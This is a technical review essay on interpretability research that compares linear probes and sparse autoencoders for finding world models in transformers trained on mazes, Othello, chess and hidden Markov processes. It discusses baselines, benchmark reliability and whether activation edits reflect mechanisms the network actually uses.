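Probing an untrained network would probably give a similar baseline. At the start of training, attention is usually spread fairly evenly, so the vector at the token that marks the start of the path would be roughly an average of the token embeddings. That average reflects how often each cell appeared but not which cells appeared together. Li and colleagues suggest a similar control, replacing f₁ with a random function, when linear functions of the input and of the activations are hard to compare directly.

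Li and colleagues ran this control in the first Othello study. Linear probes on a randomised network had an error rate of 26.7% at the first layer, compared with about 53% for always guessing "empty". (A footnote in the paper gives 47%, but that is the share of squares that are empty.) A linear function of the transcript can determine whether a square is occupied. A probe that used only this information and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5% of all squares, which is enough to explain the untrained network's score. Training reduced the linear probes' error to 20.4% at best, a much smaller improvement than a comparison with always guessing "empty" would suggest.

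Neither Ivanitskiy and colleagues nor Spies and colleagues report probing an untrained network. The closest substitute is the series of checkpoints from jirpy's training. The maze became easier to decode as training progressed, and since the prompt format stayed the same, the improvement must have come from changes in the network. Hallway's prompts also listed every connection, but it developed no clear linear map. It is a weaker control because it differs from jirpy in both size and training.

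The strength of the objection also depends on which token position the researcher examines. At a semicolon, a weighted sum over the two cell tokens just before it is enough to check whether the latest connection is AB. The decision trees for Stan and Terry could therefore succeed even if the network had done little more than copy those two cells.

For a linear probe to read individual connections at the marker that opens the path, the network must first convert each pair of cells into its own code and then gather the codes, which takes at least two layers. Copying isn't enough, because if each semicolon held the sum of its two cells' vectors and the marker summed all the semicolons, the result would again contain only cell counts. jirpy's probes were most accurate at layer 2, which fits this account, but a comparison with the counts would be more convincing.

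### Connections off the path

The "emergent" condition concerns the network's output. If the output already reveals the walls, finding them in the layers that produce it is unsurprising. The token after the marker is just the origin, which the network can copy from the prompt, but the rest of the path reveals part of the maze.

In the 3×3 example from the first section, the seven-step path uses seven of the eight connections. It also reveals three of the four walls, because an opening between two cells that are not consecutive on the path would create a loop. The only remaining question is whether (0,2) opens onto (0,1) or (1,2). A probe could therefore decode almost the entire maze from the planned route.

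The real test is therefore how accurately the probes decode connections off the path. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't report this separately, but the overall accuracy allows a rough estimate. Suppose the path takes 12 steps through a fully connected 6×6 maze. At 90% overall accuracy, the probes get about 53 of the 60 pairs of adjacent cells right. Even if these include all 12 connections on the path, the probes must also get about 41 of the other 48 pairs right, or 85%. Guessing "wall" for all 48 would get 25 right. The margin would shrink for longer paths, but the route alone seems unlikely to explain jirpy's scores.

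The condition is easier to meet for Stan and Terry because they encode each connection at its semicolon, before the target appears in the prompt.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) offer a possible reason why a network would represent more of a maze than a single path requires. They treat learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, and measure a solution's complexity by how many bits of input interact in it. They prove that solving a single task directly is never more complex than recovering the hidden variables first. With many tasks, recovering the variables once and reusing them can be simpler overall, if doing so makes enough of the tasks easier.

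One 6×6 maze allows 1,260 choices of origin and target, and we could treat each as a separate task with the same connections. The proof applies to idealised networks that find the least complex solution by this measure, so it only suggests what jirpy might have learned.

### Prediction without use

A probe can satisfy the "causal" equation on ordinary mazes even if the network doesn't use the walls that the probe decodes. If a network solves every maze and its probes read every wall correctly, the decoded walls, together with the origin and target, always predict the path. Li and colleagues give the example of activations with two parts, one containing the world model and the other containing everything the later layers read. They suggest detecting such cases by also testing the equation on activations that no real input produces, which a researcher can create by editing the network's internal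 state.

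## Do unsupervised features belong to the network or to the method?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, but they still assume that a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If the network stores its facts differently, an SAE may miss them. An SAE also returns a full list of features for any activations it receives, so some of those features may reflect the SAE's assumptions more than they reflect the network.

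### Nine board features out of 180

An informal 2024 Othello experiment gave a clear example of a miss. The experimenter trained an eight-layer transformer on 640,000 random games, then trained linear probes for 192 facts, one for each combination of square and state (empty, mine or yours).

A detector succeeded if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random position where the fact holds higher than a random position where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes succeeded for 180 of the 192 facts. The other twelve all concerned the four central squares, which are filled from the start.

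The experimenter then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer and checked every feature against every fact. Only nine features passed, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. This is easy to determine, because a square is filled once its token has appeared in the transcript. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip.

Other researchers questioned the set-up. This network predicted an illegal move about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello network. The SAE covered only one fairly late layer, and its encoder and decoder had to share weights. Using earlier layers and separate weights raised the count from 9 to 33. But another group reported very similar results from the same layer of the original network, so the weaker network probably wasn't the main cause of the low count.

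A more basic reply was that the sparsity penalty favours combinations of facts. Suppose the network adds a vector **a** of length 1 when one fact holds and a vector **b** of length 1, at right angles to **a**, when another holds. An SAE with a separate feature for each fact pays a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when both hold. A single feature for the combination, with direction (**a** + **b**)/√2, can rebuild the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. For *k* facts that hold together, the comparison is

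*k* for separate features, √*k* for one combined feature.

An SAE with spare features will therefore tend to learn common combinations of facts, even if the network stores each fact separately. Othello has many such combinations, because every position involves 64 facts, one per square. There are far too many boards for each to have its own feature, but some patterns recur. One of the SAE's features was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. Using one feature for this pattern instead of five would cut the penalty for those squares from 5 to about 2.2.

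Some commenters reasonably warned researchers not to expect an SAE's features to match their own categories, but the probes had already shown that these categories were readable in the network. The experimenter argued that a network can contain facts people understand, and an SAE can find features people understand, without those features matching those facts.

The maze SAEs of Spies and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they were trained at the semicolons. Each semicolon follows a single connection, so the SAEs had no combinations of connections to merge. The probes read whole mazes from jirpy at the marker that opens the path, where a full 6×6 maze would present 35 connections at once. An SAE trained there might well have found common stretches of corridor instead of single connections.

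### How much of the board the features contain

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of check into two scores. They trained more than 500 SAEs each on an Othello network and a chess network.

Their first score, coverage, looks for the single feature that best detects each board fact. If *G* is the set of facts, it is

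coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(fᵢ, g),

where F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations on which the fact holds, and recall is the share of the fact's occurrences on which the feature is active. F1 is 1 only if both are perfect.

The second score, board reconstruction, uses all the features together. It labels each feature with every fact that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. It then predicts a fact whenever any feature with that label is active and compares the resulting board with the real one.

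A feature for "F2 to F6 are all white" would do badly on coverage, because F2 is often white when the other squares aren't. But it would help with reconstruction, because whenever it is active, all five squares are white.

| Best result for each method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
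| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together, the SAE features captured nearly all of the Othello board, but each feature covered only some of the cases. This makes the result of 9 out of 180 look less damaging, though a researcher would still need labels to reconstruct the board from the features.

The gap in Othello coverage may also be smaller than it looks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the two scores in *From States to Dynamics* and noticed that the Othello calculation leaves out the empty squares, so it adds up scores for only 128 facts but divides by 192. This limits coverage to at most 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the average F1 over the 128 facts was 0.78, and 0.52 can't be fairly compared with the probes' 0.99.

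The score for the untrained network suggests that it does apply. With about 34 squares filled on average, each player holds about 27% of the board. A feature that is always active has perfect recall and a precision of about 27%, so its F1 is 0.42. Multiplying by two-thirds gives 0.28, almost exactly what the SAE on the untrained network scored.

The choice of SAE made a large difference too. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher on their metrics than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual label-free measures. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on one layer, with roughly the same number of features active in each. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, while a linear probe on the same layer was 99.4% accurate. Someone who had tried only the worst of the eight might have concluded that the network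 represented the board poorly.

SAEs did help Cao and colleagues with another task, detecting illegal moves without labels. Their detector measured how far the network's activations shifted between one move and the next. Its AUROC was 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best SAE. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94 on its own test games.

### Two maps that measure different things

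In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs and linear probes on an Othello network. They found the SAEs more robust and better at separating features. Their evidence was mainly two sets of heat maps of the board. For the SAEs, they took the 50 best features, all with an AUROC above 0.7, from each of ten training runs and counted how often each square appeared. For the probes, they counted the neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for each square.

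The SAE maps showed clearer patterns than the probe maps, such as strong edges and corners in the first layer. But the SAE maps count features that classify a square, while the probe maps count neurons that align with a probe, so the clearer patterns don't mean that SAEs describe the network better. The probes' classification accuracy rose through the layers, and the SAEs had no comparable score.

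Du and colleagues also found SAE features that seemed to detect stable discs, which the opponent can no longer flip. Stability would be a more interesting concept to find than the colour of a square. But a corner disc is stable as soon as a player places it, so any feature that detects a filled corner also detects stability there. The features varied between training runs and, the researchers concede, may represent simpler things, such as filled edges and corners.

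Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to systematically explain the SAE features of a network that played on a 6×6 board. Zhang listed yes-no facts about the game, then fitted a decision tree to predict from those facts when each feature was active. The trees predicted 35.8% of features nearly perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. Zhang estimates that the list lacked the facts needed to describe 13% to 20% of features.

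The network predicted legal moves almost as accurately with the SAE's reconstructed activations as with the originals. Zhang therefore attributes the remaining unexplained features to the network's representations rather than to a badly trained SAE. That would follow if no features other than the network's true ones could reconstruct the activations this well.

### Good scores from random directions

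Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested that assumption on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. The SAEs therefore had the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network.

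When every direction was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these types matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per vector, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as the researchers expect in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

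The researchers then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some of the weights were random and stayed that way:

- One version kept the feature directions in the decoder fixed at random values.
- Another kept the encoder's directions fixed, so that training could change only when each feature switched on and what it added to the reconstruction.
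- A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

The headline figures compare ordinary SAEs with the partly random ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
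| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are striking, but the soft-frozen version isn't as random as it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If **r** is the random starting direction and **f** is a true feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**f**,

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the 2024 Othello experiment, the experimenter considered 0.6 enough for a feature to classify a square almost perfectly.

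The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they did noticeably worse on some tests. They explained 58% to 60% of the variance, and the one with random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. Only about 30% of the features with random encoder directions had descriptions more than 70% accurate. On detecting concepts, however, the version with random decoder directions matched the ordinary SAE at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance.

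Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. Reconstructions as good as Zhang's show that an SAE kept the information the network needs, but not that it divided that information the way the network does.

### Benchmarks, seeds and sizes

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs on language models. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE. Most scores barely changed, but scores on one version of targeted probe perturbation varied by 23% of their average. This test deletes the features most important to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work.

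Chanin then tracked scores as SAEs trained. Scores on targeted probe perturbation and another test, spurious correlation removal, fell with more training when the tests deleted 500 features at a time. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

For a third check, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A perfect SAE, constructed from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Tests that detect a concept from a few features did best, and their scores usually rose with the quality of the SAE. But on the simplest tasks, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, although their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

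The tests were least useful for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. Those four provide little reassurance, because in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, good reconstruction was almost no indication that an SAE had found the right features.

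The features also depend on the SAE's random initialization. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different initializations share only about 30% of their features. If an SAE listed a network's basic units, we'd expect more agreement. A milder explanation is that the network has many more features than the SAE has room for, and each run finds a different selection. Even then, a feature's absence from one SAE would be weak evidence that the network lacks it.

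The size of the SAE raises a similar problem, because a larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. For example, a single maze connection could have a separate feature for each order in which the text can list its cells. Leask and others, whom Korznikov and colleagues cite, conclude that SAEs don't find one right set of basic features, or "canonical units".

### Recovering the states of a hidden process

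*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared recovered states with known ones in a simpler world, a hidden Markov model. At each step, the process is in one of four hidden states, emits one of six visible symbols, and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. Small two-layer transformers, trained only on the symbols, learned to predict the next one almost as well as possible.

To recover the hidden process, X sorted the network's activations into four clusters, used labels to match clusters to states, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The score is the average KL divergence between these recovered transition probabilities and the true ones, so lower is better. Each symbol was a good clue to the current state in the easy setting but a poor one in the hard setting.

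| Source of the recovered states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, raw activations | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Trained network, SAE features | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained network, raw activations | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The SAE made almost no difference in the easy setting and made recovery worse in the other two. In the medium setting, it removed about three-quarters of the trained network's advantage over the untrained one. This was a single small SAE with 128 features, trained for only two passes through its data, so a better one might have reduced recovery less.

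In the easy setting, the untrained network's activations revealed the transitions about as well as the trained network's did, so finding the transitions in the trained network is no evidence that it learned them. The hard setting shows how a method can impose structure. The clustering returned four states because X had set it to find four, but the transitions between them were no more accurate than random ones. The network may have represented a gradual estimate of the probabilities rather than four distinct states.

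### What the maze labels can check

The mazes give SAEs unusually good conditions. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues packed 32 directions into every dimension and used about 20 at once, whereas Stan and Terry have 512 dimensions for 84 possible connections, with only one at each semicolon. The connections are also about equally common, as Spies and colleagues note, so an SAE has no very rare ones to miss. Success here therefore doesn't mean that SAEs would do as well on a language model.

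Even so, random features remain a concern. A random direction will have a larger dot product with one of the 84 connection vectors than with the others, so each connection should rank first for about 24 of 2,048 random directions. A decision tree can pick whichever feature and threshold work best, so it might identify a connection fairly well from an SAE that had learned nothing. This would depend on how much the vector at the semicolon varies from maze to maze. Giving the trees features with random encoder directions would be an easy control to run, but Spies and colleagues don't report one of this kind.

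The match between the SAE's directions and what Stan's attention heads write is harder to explain by chance. Among 2,048 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Terry's features don't have this independent support.

The second SAE trained on Stan adds some evidence too, because it also kept the generic feature separate from the specific ones. Agreement between two SAEs isn't enough by itself, since they have the same assumptions and could share a bias. But the sparsity penalty should have pushed both towards merging the generic feature into each specific one. The length of a sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so merging could only lower the penalty or leave it unchanged.

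The generic feature stayed separate, which suggests that something in Stan varies independently of the connection, perhaps the position of the semicolon. But the pressure to merge the two features may have been weak, since the generic feature's activation reaches only 1.5 in the examples that Spies and colleagues show, compared with 12.0 for the specific feature.

Labels also make it possible to check for splitting. If Terry's SAE had separate features for the two orders of a connection's cells, either feature alone would miss about half of the positive examples, which would limit it to about 75% accuracy on the balanced data used for the decision trees. But one feature was almost perfect, so the SAE probably hadn't split the connection, even though the strongest examples for one of Terry's features all list the cells in the same order.

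These checks provide little evidence about the distributed, hard-to-interpret features that made up most of Stan's and Terry's SAEs. The researchers compared the two Stan SAEs only on the code for connections, so the other features might differ completely between training runs. If they do, they are more likely to be products of the method. Features that recur across runs but don't appear in an SAE trained on an untrained network would deserve a closer look.

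Researchers studying a language model usually have no list of true facts to compare with the features. They can still retrain the SAE, try random baselines, or calculate what the attention heads write. But without a list, they can't count what the SAE missed, and a plausible description of a feature may be their only evidence for what it represents.

Mazes could help measure how serious this loss is. One researcher could describe Terry's features from their strongest examples alone, without seeing the list of connections, and another could then score the descriptions against that list. This would test whether someone could find the connection features without labels. The decision trees did not test this, because they were trained with labels.

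## Which method finds structure the network uses?

Supporters of both methods agree that an internal map counts as a world model only if it affects what the network does. Neither a good probe score nor a stable SAE feature establishes this. Researchers usually test it with an intervention, in which they edit the map and check whether the network's path follows the edited version.

In the maze transformers, edits using SAE features worked, whereas earlier attempts using linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues conclude that SAEs are generally better suited than linear probes to isolating world models. But the two sets of edits differed in more than the method used to find the directions.

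### Opening a wall from the inside

Take the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) in the 3×3 example. To open it inside a network such as Terry, a researcher would:

1. Run the prompt through the first layer.
2. At every semicolon, use the SAE's encoder to convert the residual stream vector into 2,048 feature activations.
3. Set the feature for (1,0)–(2,0) to the highest value it reached in a small dataset.
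4. Use the decoder to turn the activations back into a vector, and put this vector in the residual stream in place of the original.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual, generate the path, and check it against the altered maze.

To close a passage, the researcher sets its feature to zero in the third step. The edit applies at every semicolon because a missing connection has no semicolon of its own. Editing all of them makes little difference when closing a passage, since the feature is almost always zero at the other semicolons.

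The decoder computes a weighted sum, so the edit has a simple form. If the feature's activation was *z* and the researcher sets it to *m*, the vector changes by

(*m* − *z*) **d**,

where **d** is the feature's direction. An edit with a linear probe also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The two methods differ only in where the vector comes from.

Spies and colleagues ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes the network had solved before the edit. In their illustrated example, they switched on Terry's feature 250, which represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry changed its path to suit the new opening.

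An edit is informative only if it changes the shortest path. The 3×3 example has four walls, and opening them has different effects:

| Wall opened | Shortest path afterwards |
|---|---|
| (1,0)–(2,0) | 1 step |
| (1,0)–(1,1) | 5 steps |
| (1,1)–(2,1) | 5 steps |
| (0,1)–(0,2) | 7 steps, by either of two routes |

The last edit tests very little, because a network unaffected by it would still give a correct answer. The first edit is also fairly weak evidence, although it looks the most dramatic. In the 2023 study, jirpy reached the target in 99.2% of branching 6×6 mazes but crossed no walls in only 84.0%, so it commonly makes the mistake of going through a wall to reach the target. An edit that only damaged the map might produce the same single step. The two five-step routes are harder to produce by accident, because the network has to use the new opening and then follow the rest of the maze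 correctly.

A good control, which Spies and colleagues don't report, would be to switch on the feature for another connection and check that this wall stays closed.

### Why adding works better than removing

In Terry, adding connections worked better than removing them, although the paper shows the success rates only in a chart. In Stan, 35% of additions worked and all removals failed.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. This would fit the text format, which has no token for a wall. But the test also favours additions. In a full 5×5 maze, an added connection appears at all 24 semicolons at its maximum strength, whereas each real connection appears at only one. Removing a connection deletes that single copy, but the prompt still lists the connection, so later layers could look up its two cells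 again and restore it. The prompt doesn't contradict an added connection, because it never mentions walls.

A useful removal also has to start from a maze with an extra connection, which creates a loop. In a loop-free maze, closing a passage on the path cuts the origin off from the target, so no correct answer remains, and closing any other passage leaves the path unchanged. In the 3×3 example, the prompt would list nine connections, including (1,0)–(2,0). The network should take one step before that connection is removed and seven after. Terry and Stan were trained only on loop-free mazes, so this maze would differ from their training data.

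Stan failed because the extra connection made the prompt longer than it could handle, so it got these mazes wrong before any edit. In the researchers' sweep, only networks with rotary position embeddings could handle longer connection lists at all. Stan's failed removals therefore don't show whether it uses its connection features. Under the researchers' scoring rule, mazes that Stan couldn't solve before the edit shouldn't have counted.

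Additions avoid this problem because they add a connection without adding any text, whereas writing a 25th connection into the prompt for a full 5×5 maze takes four more tokens and pushes the origin, target and path four positions along. Stan could sometimes solve a maze with an extra connection added internally, though it failed when the prompt listed that many connections. This suggests that Stan fails on longer prompts because it misreads the list, not because it can't find a route with that many connections. The attention patterns support this, since Stan's heads begin to collect the wrong pair of cells late in a long list.

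A 35% success rate is still low. But if every test maze had a different shortest path after the edit, a network unaffected by the edit would have scored zero.

The size of an edit also affects how well it works. When Spies and colleagues set added features to a fixed value of 10, the edits mostly worked less well. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the strongest activation they show is 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so a value of 10 is more than double what Terry's later layers would normally receive. A researcher who adds the right direction but scales it badly could easily conclude that the network doesn't use it.

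### What went wrong with the maze probes

In their 2023 study, Ivanitskiy and colleagues left interventions to future work. Spies and colleagues later wrote that intervening with probes had proved difficult in the earlier work, but they gave no success rates. It is hard to tell how thoroughly the method failed without knowing how large the edits were or how many the researchers tried.

The proposed explanation is based on Stan's compositional code. A probe finds only one direction for each connection, so an edit along that direction would also disturb the generic semicolon feature.

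A small example shows how a probe can read a fact perfectly and still be a poor tool for editing it. Suppose a network writes a connection along the vector (1, 0) and something unrelated along (1, 1). To read the connection without interference, a probe has to be at right angles to (1, 1), so it settles on (1, −1). But

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1).

Adding the probe's direction therefore strengthens the connection and weakens the unrelated fact at the same time.

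An SAE avoids this mistake because its encoder reads a feature and its decoder supplies a separate direction for editing it. Labels can also supply an editing direction. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation when a fact holds minus the average when it doesn't, so anything equally common in both groups cancels out. In the example, this would give a multiple of (1, 0). Beckmann and colleagues tried both linear-probe and difference-in-means directions for the intersections in the Manhattan network, and difference-in-means scored better.

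The explanation is therefore plausible, but it counts only against using a probe's reading direction to write, not against supervised methods in general. The SAE may not have fully separated Stan's two features either. Its directions matched what Stan's heads write only after the researchers subtracted part of the generic direction from each specific one, so switching on the specific feature may also have disturbed what all semicolons share. This could partly explain why only 35% of Stan's additions worked. Repeating the edits with the corrected direction would be an easy way to test this.

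A bigger problem is that the explanation concerns semicolons, and the probes in the 2023 study read a different token. Several other things also changed between the two studies:

| | Probe study | SAE edits |
|---|---|---|
| Network | jirpy | Terry and Stan |
| Size | 12 layers, width 256 | 6 layers, width 512 |
| Token | the marker that opens the path | every semicolon |
| Layer | most accurate at layer 2 | just after the first layer |
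| Fact | a wall on one side of a cell | a connection between two cells |

Jirpy has a standard GPT design, which normally includes learned position vectors like Stan's, so it may have a similar compositional code. But the researchers don't report training an SAE on jirpy.

The difference in tokens alone could explain the failure. The network's output at the opening marker is just the origin, which doesn't depend on the walls. An edit there can change the route only if the network attends to the marker when it chooses later cells. If it attends to the semicolons instead, it will still get the original maze, however good the probe's direction is. Arghal and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-OSS-20B. They could decode a map at the formatting tokens, but replacing one layer's activations there never changed the model's move.

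Spies and colleagues conclude that SAEs are better suited than probes "even in the absence of feature splitting", which would include networks like Terry, with one direction per connection. Terry would be the best place to test this claim, but they don't report fitting a linear probe to the residual stream at its semicolons, so their experiments don't test it.

### Othello, where probe edits work

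Edits along linear probe directions have worked in other networks. The Sudoku edits described earlier used such directions, and so did Nanda and colleagues when they changed the ownership of discs in Othello. Baldwin tested the limits of such edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*.

Baldwin trained an eight-layer transformer on 5 million random games, and it then predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Baldwin next trained linear probes to read the board from each layer. To change a square, Baldwin scaled the probe's direction for the desired state and added it to the residual stream after a single layer. In one example, flipping two discs after layer 4 eliminated moves that had become illegal and made the new legal moves about equally likely. Edits that filled an empty square could work nearly as well, even though no sequence of moves in training had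 led to a disc on an unplayed square.

Some edits had side effects. In one position, changing the disc on A1 from white to black shouldn't have affected the legal moves, but it also flipped B2 in the network's internal board. The network then gave too little probability to B4, which was a legal move on the intended board but not on the board it now represented. If **p** and **q** are the probe directions for A1 and B2, adding *c* **p** changes the reading for B2 by *c*(**q** · **p**), which is zero only if the directions are at right angles.

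Baldwin's solution was to edit the whole board at once. If the matrix *W* contains all the probe directions and **y** lists the desired readings, the replacement vector is

**x** = *W*⁺ **y**,

where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse for matrices that have no exact one. This takes the overlaps into account. In the earlier example, the probes for the connection and the unrelated fact would be (1, −1) and (0, 1). Inverting them together gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), the directions in which the network writes. So a full set of probes can sometimes repair the flaw that a single probe has.

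The new vector replaced the entire residual stream after one layer, including anything else the network had stored there. Baldwin ran about 28,000 such tests, swapping in boards from other games and measuring how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. Edits after layers 4 and 5 worked best, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. The network mostly rebuilt the original board from the moves in the prompt if the edit came too early, and if it came too late, the new vector lacked results the network had already computed for choosing a move.

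*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also finds that Othello networks use linear board information only in certain layers and at certain points in the game. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the representation a probe found. In jirpy, the layer where the probes were most accurate may not have been the best one to edit.

But an accurate probe's direction may not steer the network well. Baldwin trained another transformer on games where the players favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. Editing along its directions sometimes changed the network's preferred move, but never fully removed the old preference, and stronger edits made legal and illegal moves similarly likely. The edits also disturbed the network's internal representation of the board. Probes on the original network,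 which had never seen biased players, identified the corner with up to 93% accuracy, so most of the information needed to identify it was available from the board alone.

These results show that linear probes can sometimes find structure a network uses, but they don't prove that probes would have worked in the maze networks. An Othello network predicts its next move at the same token where the researcher edits the board, while a maze network may have to retrieve each connection from elsewhere in the prompt.

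*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) uses linear probes in a similar way on transformers that solve Rubik's cubes. It overwrites the network's representation of one cube state with another and treats a higher success rate as a sign that the network depends more on that representation. The success rate also depends on how good the edit is, so a poor direction could make a network seem independent of a representation that it uses.

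### When an edit succeeds for the wrong reason

Even a successful edit can be misleading about which structure a network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit could change the output by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose that a direction **u** distinguishes mazes with an open passage from mazes with a wall, but no later layer reads it. A second direction **n** can make the network step through the passage, but normally has the same value in both kinds of maze. Neither direction explains how the network usually chooses its path. Now consider a mixture of the two,

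**v** = (**u** + **n**)/√2,

where **u** and **n** have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose the open and walled mazes differ by an amount δ along **u** and not at all along **n**. If a researcher takes the value along **v** from the open maze and copies it into the walled one, the activations change by

(δ/√2) **v** = (δ/2)(**u** + **n**).

The difference along **u** has caused a change along **n**, which now changes the path. The researcher would see the predicted behaviour and might conclude that **v** was part of the network's map.

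Makelov and colleagues found examples of this problem using distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for directions whose replacement produces a chosen output. They expect the problem to be common inside feed-forward layers, where many directions have no effect on the output of the next set of weights. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to it, which is somewhat reassuring because the maze experiments edited the residual stream. Unlike DAS, probes and SAEs aren't trained on the effects of edits, so their training doesn't favor a dormant direction that happens to control the output.

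Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions can be genuine parts of a distributed representation. They also criticise the proposed test for spotting illusions. This test removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore, then checks whether the edit still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to a tiny network with three hidden units, whose values are *x*, 0 and *x*, and whose output is

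0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*.

The third unit carries the signal, so its direction should pass the test. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets the unit to 5, the output becomes 5. But if the researcher first removes the part of the direction that has no effect through the output weights, the same edit gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the only direction everyone agrees is genuine.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real language models is weak. In one task, the feed-forward edits changed the final answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although they did shift the model's relative scores for the possible answers. These are good reasons to doubt how common the problem is and whether the test can detect it, but an edit could still succeed through a route the network rarely or never uses.

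Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that possibility by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so they could be switched off after an edit to see how much of the effect disappeared. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Between 81% and 100% of its successful edits relied mostly on these pathways. Measuring the distance from an edited activation to its nearest normal neighbour didn't reveal the problem, because misleading edits on this task tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine edits were.

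In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. About 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where DAS was barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen caution that their method is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures are encouraging but aren't a complete count of hidden pathways.

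The maze additions create unusual activations. A semicolon normally represents only the connection before it, but after the edit every semicolon in the prompt also represents the added connection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that SAE reconstructions, edits based on mean differences, and DAS can all move activations away from their natural distribution. They point out that this is often harmless, for example if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, and we can't tell which happened from a correct output alone.

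Removals may be better evidence of normal use than additions, even though they work less often, because taking away something the network put there itself is less likely to activate a dormant pathway. To the extent that removals worked in Terry, they suggest that its later layers normally read the connection from that semicolon.

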